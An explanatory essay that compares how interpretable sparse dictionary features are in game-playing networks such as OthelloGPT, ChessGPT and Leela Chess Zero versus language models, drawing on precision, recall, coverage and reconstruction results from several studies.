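# Are Sparse Dictionary Features Easier to Interpret in Game-Playing Networks than in Language Models?

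## Dictionaries, game networks and what "interpretable" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking its internal states into parts. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions that can reconstruct each internal state by combining only a few of them. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each input. Researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is active and try to give it a name, such as "Korean text" or "my knight is on f3". They have trained dictionaries on language models and on networks that play chess, Othello and smaller games.

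One view is that sparse dictionary features are easier to interpret in game-playing networks than in language models, because the rules of a game define its concepts exactly and a program can check whether each one holds. The opposing view is that game networks store the board in forms that dictionaries recover poorly: relative to the player to move, assembled from reusable parts, or spread over many squares. Both views could be partly right, because people use "interpretable" to mean several different things.

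### From activations to features

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Each number comes from one neuron, and a neuron often doesn't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

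The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, which works only because few features are present on any one input. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) still treats superposition as a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really made of features or can just be conveniently described that way after the fact.

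A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, a vector of length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength on this input and is never negative, and b is a constant offset. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

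where W is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following sum small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number and strength of active features. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has numbers. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features, using 8 billion activation vectors. Many combinations of directions could then reproduce x equally well, and the penalty makes the problem solvable by favoring sparse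 ones. It also makes active features weaker than they should be for the best reconstruction. Top-K designs drop the penalty, keep the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

A transcoder is closely related to an SAE. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and is trained to predict that layer's output. Its features therefore describe a step of the network's computation, while an SAE's features describe the network's state.

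The training loss contains no term for meaning. It penalizes squared error, which depends on how the activations are scaled. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) tested the effect of scaling on synthetic data whose true directions they had chosen. They stretched some directions a hundred times more than others. An SAE trained on the stretched data found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.506 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Undoing the stretch raised this to 0.913, although both versions of the data held the same information. In another experiment, the true directions belonged to the stretched space, and undoing the stretch lowered the score from 0.836 to 0.482. No scaling is therefore right in general, and with a real network nobody knows the true directions beforehand.

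To train a linear probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then labels many inputs according to whether it holds and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. An SAE needs only unlabelled activations (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023), so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but its features don't come with names.

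A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way the player's character would move and another to predict which way the boxes would move. Both predicted fairly well. But when the researchers edited the network's activations to change the probes' outputs, the character's action changed accordingly in an average of 7.1% of cases with the character probe and 49.3% with the box probe. Similarly, a dictionary feature can track a fact that has little effect on the network's decisions.

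### Four kinds of network

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two models trained on transcripts of games, OthelloGPT and ChessGPT. Both have the architecture of a small language model, with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. OthelloGPT trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so its training did not reward strategy. ChessGPT trained on 16 million human games, read one character at a time ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), and it produces a legal move 99.8% of the time. Neither model receives the board as input, so if its activations represent the board, it computes the board from the moves.

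Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, takes the board as its input. Its recent networks are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that a transformer processes at one position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how each square starts with twelve numbers marking which piece, if any, stands there, and how the board is turned to the perspective of the side to move. A dictionary feature in such a network is active at a particular square, which makes it much easier to work out what the feature represents. In ChessGPT, a feature is active at a character in the game record. Precision figures for Leela therefore typically count squares, while those for ChessGPT count positions.

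Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The most closely studied Sokoban network is small (1.29 million parameters) and convolutional, meaning that it repeats the same computation at every square of the grid. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels. Each of its three main layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found labels for 75, many of which mark the direction in which a box or the character will later leave a square. They trained no dictionary on the network, so their findings are evidence about how legible a game network can be, but only indirect evidence about dictionaries.

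Language models proper learn from ordinary text. They range from the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues to commercial systems, and researchers still use dictionaries to study them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool for finding features linked to distress or to a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, but calls many features "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens.

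The categories overlap a little. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models that learned tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. It trains its SAEs on general text rather than on the game because earlier work had found that SAEs trained on narrow data yield features that look clean but reflect the data more than the model. This problem is relevant to every game dictionary, though it is less of a concern for ChessGPT, which learned only from chess records. Still, chess games are repetitive, and a clean-looking feature may reflect a common opening as much as a concept the network has.

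### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In the weakest sense, a feature is interpretable if a person can look at the inputs that activate it most, see a pattern and name it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) relied on a human rater in this way, and called the method an imperfect but reasonable proxy for "an inherently qualitative concept". But the inputs that activate a feature most strongly often show the clearest pattern, and a name that fits them may not fit the rest.

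A stronger demand is that someone can check the feature's name against inputs that weren't used to choose it. Games are unusually good for this because a program can do the checking. Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property as a function that takes a game board and returns 1 or 0, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 properties of this kind, from twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, and Othello has 128, from two colours of disc. For chess, the researchers added properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. Once a property is written down, a program can replay the moves, compute the property and compare it with the feature's activity without human judgment. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for Leela with hand-written rules, such as that a feature should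 be active on squares the player's own knight can reach.

Language-model researchers also test the names they give features, but by other means. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 70B reads forty text snippets on which a feature is active, drawn evenly from ten bands of activation strength, and writes an explanation. An automated pipeline then scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on further snippets. A name can fail this test, but another language model judges whether a snippet fits the explanation, and there is no equivalent of a game's true board state to check that judgment against.

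Even in a game, the check covers only the concepts that somebody wrote down. A feature that tracks a real pattern will look like a failure if the researchers have no rule for that pattern. A feature can also match a rule closely without the network using it for anything. Bricken and colleagues guard against this by also asking that people can interpret the downstream effects of changing a feature's strength, and that this interpretation agrees with the feature's name.

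In the most demanding sense, a dictionary is interpretable if its features together account for what the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* connects this with "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and so guaranteeing that it will not behave dangerously. Even a large dictionary of well-named features can't provide that guarantee if it lacks one that matters for safety. In chess and Othello, the board provides at least a partial list of the properties that the features should represent, and Karvonen and colleagues based two scores on it. Coverage uses the best single feature for each property, while board reconstruction combines many features to recover the whole position.

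Language has no such list, so researchers commonly measure "loss recovered" instead. They replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token, compared with deleting the activations altogether. If the model's normal loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 6.0 and the reconstruction gives 2.4, the dictionary has recovered 90% of the gap. This measures how much useful information the reconstruction preserves, so a dictionary could score well with features that nobody can name.

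### Precision, recall and F1

Naming, checking and completeness are separate questions, even for a single feature. Suppose a feature fires (its activation passes some threshold) on 100 chess positions, 98 of which have a knight on f3. If the whole sample contains 400 positions with a knight on f3, the feature misses 302 of them.

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 98/100 = 0.98. Recall is the share of true cases on which the feature fires: 98/400 = 0.245. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high:

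F1 = 2 × 0.98 × 0.245 / (0.98 + 0.245) ≈ 0.39

Someone who looks only at the 100 firings will confidently name this feature "knight on f3" and will almost always be right when it fires, even though the feature misses three quarters of the knights on f3.

Real features can have a much larger gap between precision and recall. Lin and colleagues list one in Leela that fires on the starting square of the network's preferred move, with 88.0% precision and 1.7% recall, for an F1 of about 0.03. They also report a feature for the player's own pawns with 100% precision and recall. They attribute some of the low recall in their list to feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one broad concept among several narrower features. If that is right, low recall may reflect a poorly chosen name more than a flaw in the feature. A feature named "knight on f3" could really represent "knight on f3 behind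 an unmoved pawn", and its recall would rise under the narrower name.

Splitting also means that every individual feature can have a low F1 even if the dictionary misses nothing, because several narrow features can together cover all 400 positions. Pooling the features shows their combined coverage, but the result is less clear. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under two related rules, counts a concept as detected if any feature in a group fires, and acknowledges that this can hide redundancy among the features.

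F1 also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the sample above contained 1,000 positions. A useless feature that fired on all of them would have precision 0.4 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.57, which is higher than the 0.39 of the feature that is almost never wrong. In a sample of 10,000 positions with the same 400 knights, the useless feature would score 0.08. An F1 score means little without a trivial classifier's score on the same data for comparison. This is one reason to be wary of comparing scores across games, and even more so between a game and a body of text.

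### No common scale

The best way to settle the question would be to have the same judges rate features from game networks and language models using the same procedure. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested one network design on both chess and natural language. They note that there is no universal metric for interpretability, so for chess they use coverage of board-state properties. That score cannot be applied to natural language because text has no board state. Xiao and Wilson applied the same measures to SAEs from game policies and from language models, but those measures assess how faithfully the SAEs reconstruct their inputs and outputs.

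Two papers come closest to using a shared scale, as both rate features from 1 to 5 for "activation consistency" and "complexity". In Lin and colleagues' study, three chess players scored features from Leela without knowing their source. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency and 2.25 for complexity, against 2.05 and 1.45 for ordinary neurons. *Towards Universality* (2024) applied scales with the same names to language-model features, but its rater was a language model that read ten short passages per feature. Its complexity scale is also tied to text. A feature for a single token such as an opening bracket scores 1, and one for "feelings of togetherness" scores 5, but it's unclear what a chess concept such as a knight fork would score. Any difference between the two papers' averages would therefore reflect the raters at least as much as the features.

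The comparison therefore has to draw on separate studies, which differ in their networks, dictionaries and criteria for success. This makes contrasts within a study more reliable than differences between studies. The same three players rated Leela's transcoder features far higher than its neurons, which is decent evidence that dictionaries help in chess, but it doesn't establish whether they help more there than in language.

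## The view that games yield clearer features

The argument for games is that their exact rules make a feature's name easy to refute. If a researcher names a feature "check", thousands of labelled positions could contradict that name. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) chose chess for this exactness in *Playing Dumb*, which studies whether a network that imitates weak players lacks knowledge or fails to use it. Skill and knowledge are both hard to measure in natural language, but in chess they could write code to determine whether each of 172 concepts, from control of a square to the safety of the queen, applies to a given board.

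The rules also define mistakes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sorted illegal Othello moves into three kinds (onto an occupied square, without trapping any opposing discs, or out of turn) and used them to compare eight types of SAE. Their detector measures how far OthelloGPT's internal state shifts from one move to the next. On the raw activations, it ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. The best type of SAE raised this to about 75%, and some others did not improve it. These results are modest, but the comparison was possible only because the researchers knew which moves were legal.

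Zhang (2026) also argues, in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, that a dictionary's failures are easier to diagnose in a small network. When a dictionary for a large language model fails to capture some behavior, the cause could be the dictionary's design, too little training, or the model itself, which may not store the information sparsely. Ruling out the first two takes an enormous amount of compute for a large model. For a small Othello network, a researcher can keep training the dictionary until the network plays almost as well with it in place as without it.

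### Names that survive and names that fail

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best-known examples. They count a chess feature as high-precision for a property if its precision is at least 0.95. One such feature detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move. Another detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. A third detects moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, also anywhere on the board.

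ChessGPT's input contains only the moves, so the network had to infer these facts from them. The knight feature is the weakest evidence of the three, since the text "Nf3" appears early in many games and a feature could often be right just by tracking whether it had appeared. It is harder to explain a feature that works for a rook and queen on any squares this way. SAEs trained on a copy of the network with random weights also did very badly on coverage and board reconstruction, which suggests that the features reflect something the network learned. But Karvonen and colleagues add that many of their features track surface properties of the text, such as the presence of a certain token.

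In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined thirty features that the earlier study had found to be perfect classifiers for "the player to move is in check". For each feature, they collected the positions with the highest activations and used code to identify which piece was attacking the king and from where. Several features turned out to be more specific than "check". One fired for checks by a knight, another for checks by a rook or queen from the side, and two overlapping features for checks by a rook or queen from above. Nearly all of these more specific features had a few examples that didn't fit, and many of the other features had no intuitive description. The project took five days, and they warn that it may contain bugs.

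They then raised all thirty features to 30% of their maximum activation. This increased the network's score for "K", the character that begins a king move, whether or not White was in check. It also raised the scores of characters that cannot occur at that point in a game record. Kutasov and Steinberg suspect that some of the thirty features belong to other parts of the notation. Almost half the features in the dictionary fire mainly at one kind of place in the record, such as after a period or after the "x" that marks a capture.

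Kutasov and Steinberg's last test used a redundancy in chess notation. A "+" follows every move that gives check, although the moves alone determine whether the king is in check. When they deleted the "+", the thirty features almost never fired even though the king was still in check, so "in check" was the wrong name for them. The network's probability of producing a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, but they would expect a larger drop if the check no longer affected its predictions. The network also predicts the "+" about 97% of the time, which it could hardly do without computing that the move gives check. It therefore has some representation of check that these thirty features do not capture.

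This favors games as a research setting, because deleting one character exposed the error without anyone having to judge whether a description sounded right. But it counts against the features, which had perfect scores until then. Ground truth from ordinary game records could not have exposed the error, however many games were correctly labelled, because the "+" and the check always occur together in them. Separating the two required an input that doesn't occur naturally, and researchers can construct such inputs for language models too.

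### Decomposing Leela Chess Zero

Lin and colleagues carried out the most thorough chess study. They set out to replace every attention and MLP layer of a Leela network with sparse parts. The network, BT4, has 15 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. For each MLP layer they trained a transcoder. For each attention layer they trained a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, which splits the layer into thousands of tiny units that each carry a single number between squares. The activation of one unit at square i is

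zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at square j, w is a learned direction used to extract one number from xⱼ, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that square j receives when the unit computes its output at square i. Each term in the sum comes from one source square, so a researcher can see both where a Lorsa feature is active and which squares contributed to its activation. One such feature is active on the squares next to the player's king, and its activation comes mostly from the king's square.

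Each transcoder and each Lorsa has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. Lin and colleagues trained them on 800 million tokens from games played on the website Lichess and kept another 100 million for analysis. Each board takes 64 tokens, so the training data amount to about 12.5 million boards.

To name a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule for them. The simplest rules require a certain piece on the square. Longer ones might require that a piece can reach the square within two moves, or that at most two pieces stand in the way. A feature counts as active on a square if it exceeds 10% of its maximum. These are some of the results, counted over squares:

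| What the rule requires of the square | Dictionary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds an opponent's knight | Transcoder, layer 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The player's pawn can capture a piece there | Transcoder, layer 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The network's preferred move ends there | Transcoder, layer 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The player's knight can reach it | Lorsa, layer 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
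| The players can exchange queens there | Transcoder, layer 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate in one there | Transcoder, layer 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The network's preferred move starts there | Transcoder, layer 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The perfect score in the first row is not very impressive, because Leela's input already marks which piece stands on each square, and a layer-0 feature for knights mostly repeats that input. The precision in the last row is better than it looks, because only one square in 64 is the starting square of the preferred move, and a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 1.6%. But if feature splitting explains that row's low recall, dozens of other features must cover the remaining cases, and Lin and colleagues' table has no other feature of this kind.

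The tactical features are hard for this view to explain. A threat of mate in one is as exactly defined as the position of a knight, yet the feature named after it is right only 67% of the time. Lin and colleagues reply that yes-or-no rules are harsh because they count every weak activation on an irrelevant square as an error. That may explain some of the errors, although the 10% threshold already removes the weakest activations. These threats are also rare, so 67% is far above chance.

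A bigger problem is that the table is a selection of 21 entries from dictionaries that contain about 490,000 features in total. It shows that features with checkable meanings exist in Leela, but not how common they are.

Three chess players, rated over 2100, over 2000 and over 1000, scored the features blind, which at least allows the different kinds of feature to be compared on equal terms. For consistency, transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5, Lorsa features 3.73 and MLP neurons 2.05. The players saw the Lorsa features without their source squares, which probably made those features harder to interpret. They also scored Lorsa features as the most complex of the three kinds, at 2.54 out of 5.

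Chess also lets researchers check a feature against the piece it is named after. Lin and colleagues study a position in which White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2 raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Keeping the pawn but switching off only the "own pawn" feature on g2 raises it to 90.6%, so in this position switching off the feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be to delete a word, but that also changes the grammar and length of the input.

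The pawn feature is in layer 0, so it too is close to the input. A harder case in the same position is a Lorsa feature for squares that the opponent's rook defends along its row. Copying its activation onto h7, which the rook does not defend, cut the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 9.3%. A decrease is expected if the feature's label is correct. Both results come from one position, which Lin and colleagues chose as an illustration.

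Jiao and colleagues ran a related test over many positions using Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They gathered positions where it blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. In the lowest rating band, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Strengthening SAE features linked to the relevant chess concept raised this to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The concept labels were evidently good enough to identify features that influence the move, but not everything that does, because retraining only the network's final layer raised the figure to 82.8%.

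All of this makes features easier to check, but it helps less with naming them. Lin and colleagues found that language models were still unreliable at interpreting Leela's features, even when given the board and the active squares. The researchers were also unable to interpret some features, including "dense" ones, which are active on a large share of inputs.

### A less selective sample

Monroe and colleagues come closer to measuring how common nameable features are. Their network, Maia-3, also predicts human moves and has one token per square. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two of its eight layers and annotated the first features in each layer. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so this is roughly a random sample. Of the 38 features with captions, 31 have a name, or 82%, with a sampling error of plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Six of the others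 are labeled "not interpretable" and one "not fully interpretable".

Many captions describe real chess situations, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop or an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank. But Monroe and colleagues chose these two layers partly because they seemed the most interpretable in early exploration, so the rate for the whole network could well be lower. They also wrote the captions from the strongest activations and did not test them with code, although this is possible in chess. Some captions would probably do badly in such a test. One reads "Either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and several contain "usually" or "often".

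Monroe and colleagues report that they found some features hard to interpret from whole positions but clear once they saw which square was active. That advantage comes from the network's design, not from the rules of chess.

### A game with only two rules

If exact rules make features clear, features should be clearest in a very simple game. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts shapes into four buckets and has to discover from rejected moves which of two rules applies. Every shape goes in a different bucket under each rule. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other.

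*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* describes individual features that closely match particular moves in this game. One fires when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. These moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing between two rules. Another fires when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2.

Groups of features did worse. For each shape and each bucket, the researchers collected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted the shape or bucket as present if any of them fired. Average recall was 0.892, but average precision was 0.617. For the four buckets alone, recall was 1.000 and precision was 0.513.

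Even in a game this small, features that look clean individually can together give a poor account of a concept. Suppose four features fire 100 times each, and each is right 80 times. If they all fire on the same 80 correct cases but each makes 20 different mistakes, the group fires on 80 correct cases and 80 wrong ones, for a precision of only 0.5.

The dictionary's training loss also contained an extra term that rewarded accurate prediction of the agent's action. The bucket is part of the action, so this term pushed the features toward some of the same concepts that the researchers later tested for. An ordinary SAE might have captured those concepts less completely.

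### Othello, layer by layer

Zhang avoided the selection problem by scoring every feature that fired often enough to score. The six-layer network learned Othello on a 6×6 board from millions of random games, and it picks legal moves with 99.62% accuracy. Zhang trained a transcoder and an SAE for each layer, and accuracy stayed at 99.29% or higher with any one of them in place.

Zhang tested how well facts about the game predict a feature, whereas Karvonen and colleagues tested how well a feature predicts a fact about the board. Zhang used about 700 yes-or-no facts, including what stands on each square, which discs have just flipped and where the last six moves went. For each feature, an algorithm built a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions up to ten levels deep, to predict when the feature fires. Zhang calls a feature highly interpretable if its tree reaches an F1 above 0.99.

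| Layer | Transcoder features with F1 above 0.99 | SAE features with F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The early features in the Othello network have very simple rules. One in layer 0 is active whenever squares 22 and 27 are both empty. A layer-1 feature detects the end of the game, firing when the board has at least 28 discs and there are fewer than three legal moves. Layer 4 still has a feature for an opponent's disc on square 8, with an F1 of 0.959, but about three quarters of the interpretable features in that layer need trees of five to ten levels.

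The 58.1% in the first row is the most favorable number in the study. Zhang left out features with fewer than three examples of firing or of not firing, and in layer 0 this removed more than half of the 543 features that ever fire. As a share of all 543, the figure is about 28%. Pooling all six layers gives 7% for transcoders and 14% for SAEs, because the last layer has by far the most features.

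Zhang also fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of firings and non-firings, which inflates F1 scores for rare features. A tree that is right about 99% of firings and 99% of non-firings has an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample. If the feature actually fires on 100 tokens out of 10,000, the tree will correctly flag 99 of those and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so its precision will be 50% and its F1 about 0.66.

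Part of the decline could come from the dictionaries. The layer 5 transcoder is hardly sparse, since it uses an average of 228 active features to produce an output of 128 numbers. But in layers 1 to 4 the average is between 10 and 30, similar to layer 0, and most of the decline has happened by layer 4.

This is a serious problem for the simple form of the view. The cleanest features are closest to the input, where they mostly record which moves have been played. A language model's early layers also receive their tokens directly, so this success isn't special to games. The deeper layers of the Othello network must compute which moves are legal. The rules define legality as precisely as they define an empty square, but the features involved in computing it mostly have no short description. These unclear features also matter for accuracy. Zhang searched for the smallest set of transcoder features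 in each layer that would keep accuracy at about 99.5%. In layer 0, 150 of the 291 features in this set had an F1 above 0.99, compared with 2 of 800 in layer 5.

Some clear features remain in the deeper layers, and the network uses them. In one game, Zhang switched off nine layer-4 features associated with the opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, and switching off an unrelated feature had no effect. All six of Zhang's interventions used this game, so we can't infer from them how often such features matter.

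Zhang's explanation is that the list of facts is too short. To test this, Zhang replaced each tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. If single trees were too simple to describe the features, forests should have done much better, but they rarely did. A single tree reached an F1 above 0.9 for about 70% of features. Both methods failed on another 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features, and Zhang concludes that none of the 700 facts describes them adequately.

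A tree can predict a feature without making it understandable, so the 70% figure, though much higher than those in the table, doesn't by itself show that the features are easier to interpret. In layer 5, 71% of transcoder features have an F1 above 0.9, but Zhang says that most of these depend on deep, complicated trees that people can't really understand. A ten-level tree can contain 1,023 questions.

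Zhang also argues that the unexplained features must reflect the network itself, because accuracy hardly changes when a dictionary is in place. This inference is uncertain because the dictionaries were trained for correct predictions and sparsity, with no term for matching the network's original activations. A dictionary with 8,192 features could have learned to make correct predictions differently from the original network. Some of the unclear features in layer 5, and some of the clear ones in layer 0, might therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the network.

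If Zhang is right about the missing facts, a weaker form of the view still holds. A researcher who suspects that a feature tracks a new pattern of discs can write the pattern as code, add it to the list and see whether the F1 rises, which is a cleaner test than any available for language. But someone has to think of the pattern first, and the rules of Othello define only the squares, discs and legal moves, not the intermediate steps in a network's computation.

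## The view that dictionaries miss much of what game networks encode

Most of the studies above start from a feature and look for a rule that fits it. Others start from a fact about the board and look for a feature that matches it. This second approach gives much worse results, which are the main evidence that dictionaries miss much of what game networks encode.

### Nine board facts out of 180

In early 2024, Robert Huben tried this on a version of OthelloGPT that he had trained. He first needed a list of facts that the network represents, so he trained linear probes on its activations after layer 6. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as empty, holding a disc of the player to move, or holding an opponent's disc, which gives 192 yes-or-no facts.

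He scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case where the fact is true above a random case where it is false. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 facts. The other twelve concern the four central squares, which hold discs from the start of the game.

Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer and, for each fact, looked for a single feature that could classify it. Only nine of the 180 facts had a feature with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine were about whether a square is empty. These facts are easy because a square outside the center is empty until its name appears in the list of moves. It is harder to work out whose disc is on a square, since discs change color whenever the opponent traps them. The best feature for such a fact scored 0.86, and it concerned a corner,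 where discs never change color. Away from the corners, the best score was 0.83.

Several weaknesses of the study could explain part of this result. Huben's network was trained on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%. The probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for probes on better networks. The SAE had tied weights, meaning that it used the same direction to detect a feature and to write it back into the reconstruction. This is a handicap when feature directions overlap, because the best direction for detecting a feature then usually differs from the best one for reconstructing it. The SAE was also trained on only 100,000 games, and one reader suggested using ten to a hundred times more data. Its reconstructions left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and Huben had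 not checked whether the network could still predict legal moves when using them.

Untying the weights and moving to an earlier layer raised the count from 9 to 33 of the 180 facts. Meanwhile, a separate team trained SAEs of various sizes on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT and reported results extremely similar to Huben's first ones, but published no figures. A badly trained network is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

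The 0.9 threshold is also stricter than it looks. A feature that never fires on false cases has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × recall, because it ranks the true cases it catches above every false case and ties on the rest. It therefore needs a recall of 0.8 to reach the threshold. A feature that fires on half of the true cases and no false ones would score 0.75, and Huben's test would count the fact as missing.

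In *Alternative sparsity methods*, Quaisley (2024) tried to find more good features in layer 3 of Huben's network by changing how the SAE enforces sparsity. The standard penalty gave 29 good features, and training with no penalty gave one, so sparsity helps. Keeping only the K largest strengths gave 34. The best result was 45, from a "leaky" version that keeps the K largest and shrinks the others to at most 0.5 instead of deleting them. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but even the best method found only a quarter of the facts.

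Quaisley suspects that OthelloGPT may not store the board one square at a time. Discs in Othello tend to form lines of one color, since a single move can turn over a whole line. Huben had found a feature that was active when all five squares from F2 to F6 were white, and more weakly active when the five squares next to them were white. This feature is easy to understand, but it is a poor detector for a white disc on F4, because F4 can be white when the other four squares are not all white.

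### Two scores for the same dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues avoided most of the weaknesses in Huben's study. They used the original OthelloGPT, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of their two networks, and gave each SAE 300 million tokens. Their two scores, coverage and board reconstruction, both start by turning each feature into a yes-or-no classifier. Feature i fires on an activation x if

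fᵢ(x) > t · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the largest strength that the feature reaches on the data and t is a fraction such as 0, 0.1 or 0.2. For a list G of board-state properties,

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxᵢ F1(fᵢ, g)

Coverage follows Huben's approach but uses F1 instead of AUROC and averages the scores instead of applying a cutoff. Each property gets the F1 score of its best single feature, so coverage is 1 only if every property has a feature with a perfect score.

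Board reconstruction takes two steps. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each feature with every property that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. A feature can get several labels or none. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds if any of the features carrying its label fires. If P(x) is the board predicted in this way, b(x) is the true board and N is the number of test positions, then

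Reconstruction = (1/N) Σₓ F1(P(x), b(x))

Here F1 compares the predicted and true pieces on one board, ignoring empty squares. Both scores use the value of t that gives the best result.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
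| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage scores support Huben's conclusion that single features are usually poor detectors of single squares. But the reconstruction scores show that the features together encode most of the board state, and nearly all of it in Othello. Looking at only one of the two scores would therefore give a misleading impression of the dictionary.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. An appendix to the same paper gives lower scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The chess scores also depend heavily on the sensible choice to ignore pieces that are still on their starting squares. Just after the first layer, ChessGPT's activations contain very little information about the board, and an SAE trained there gets a reconstruction score of 0.01. It scores 0.52 if the starting squares count, because early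 on, anyone who knows how far a game has progressed can guess where most of the pieces are.

The Othello coverage score may be too low for a different reason. Cao and colleagues reused the scoring code and found that it divides by 192 properties although only 128 can score, since the other 64 concern empty squares. Coverage therefore can't exceed 128/192, or about 0.67. If the 2024 score of 0.52 was calculated the same way, the average F1 over the 128 properties that can score is about 0.78, and single features track Othello discs considerably better than reported. The figure for random weights would also rise, to about 0.4. The correction may not apply, however, because the formula that Karvonen and colleagues published doesn't have this limit.

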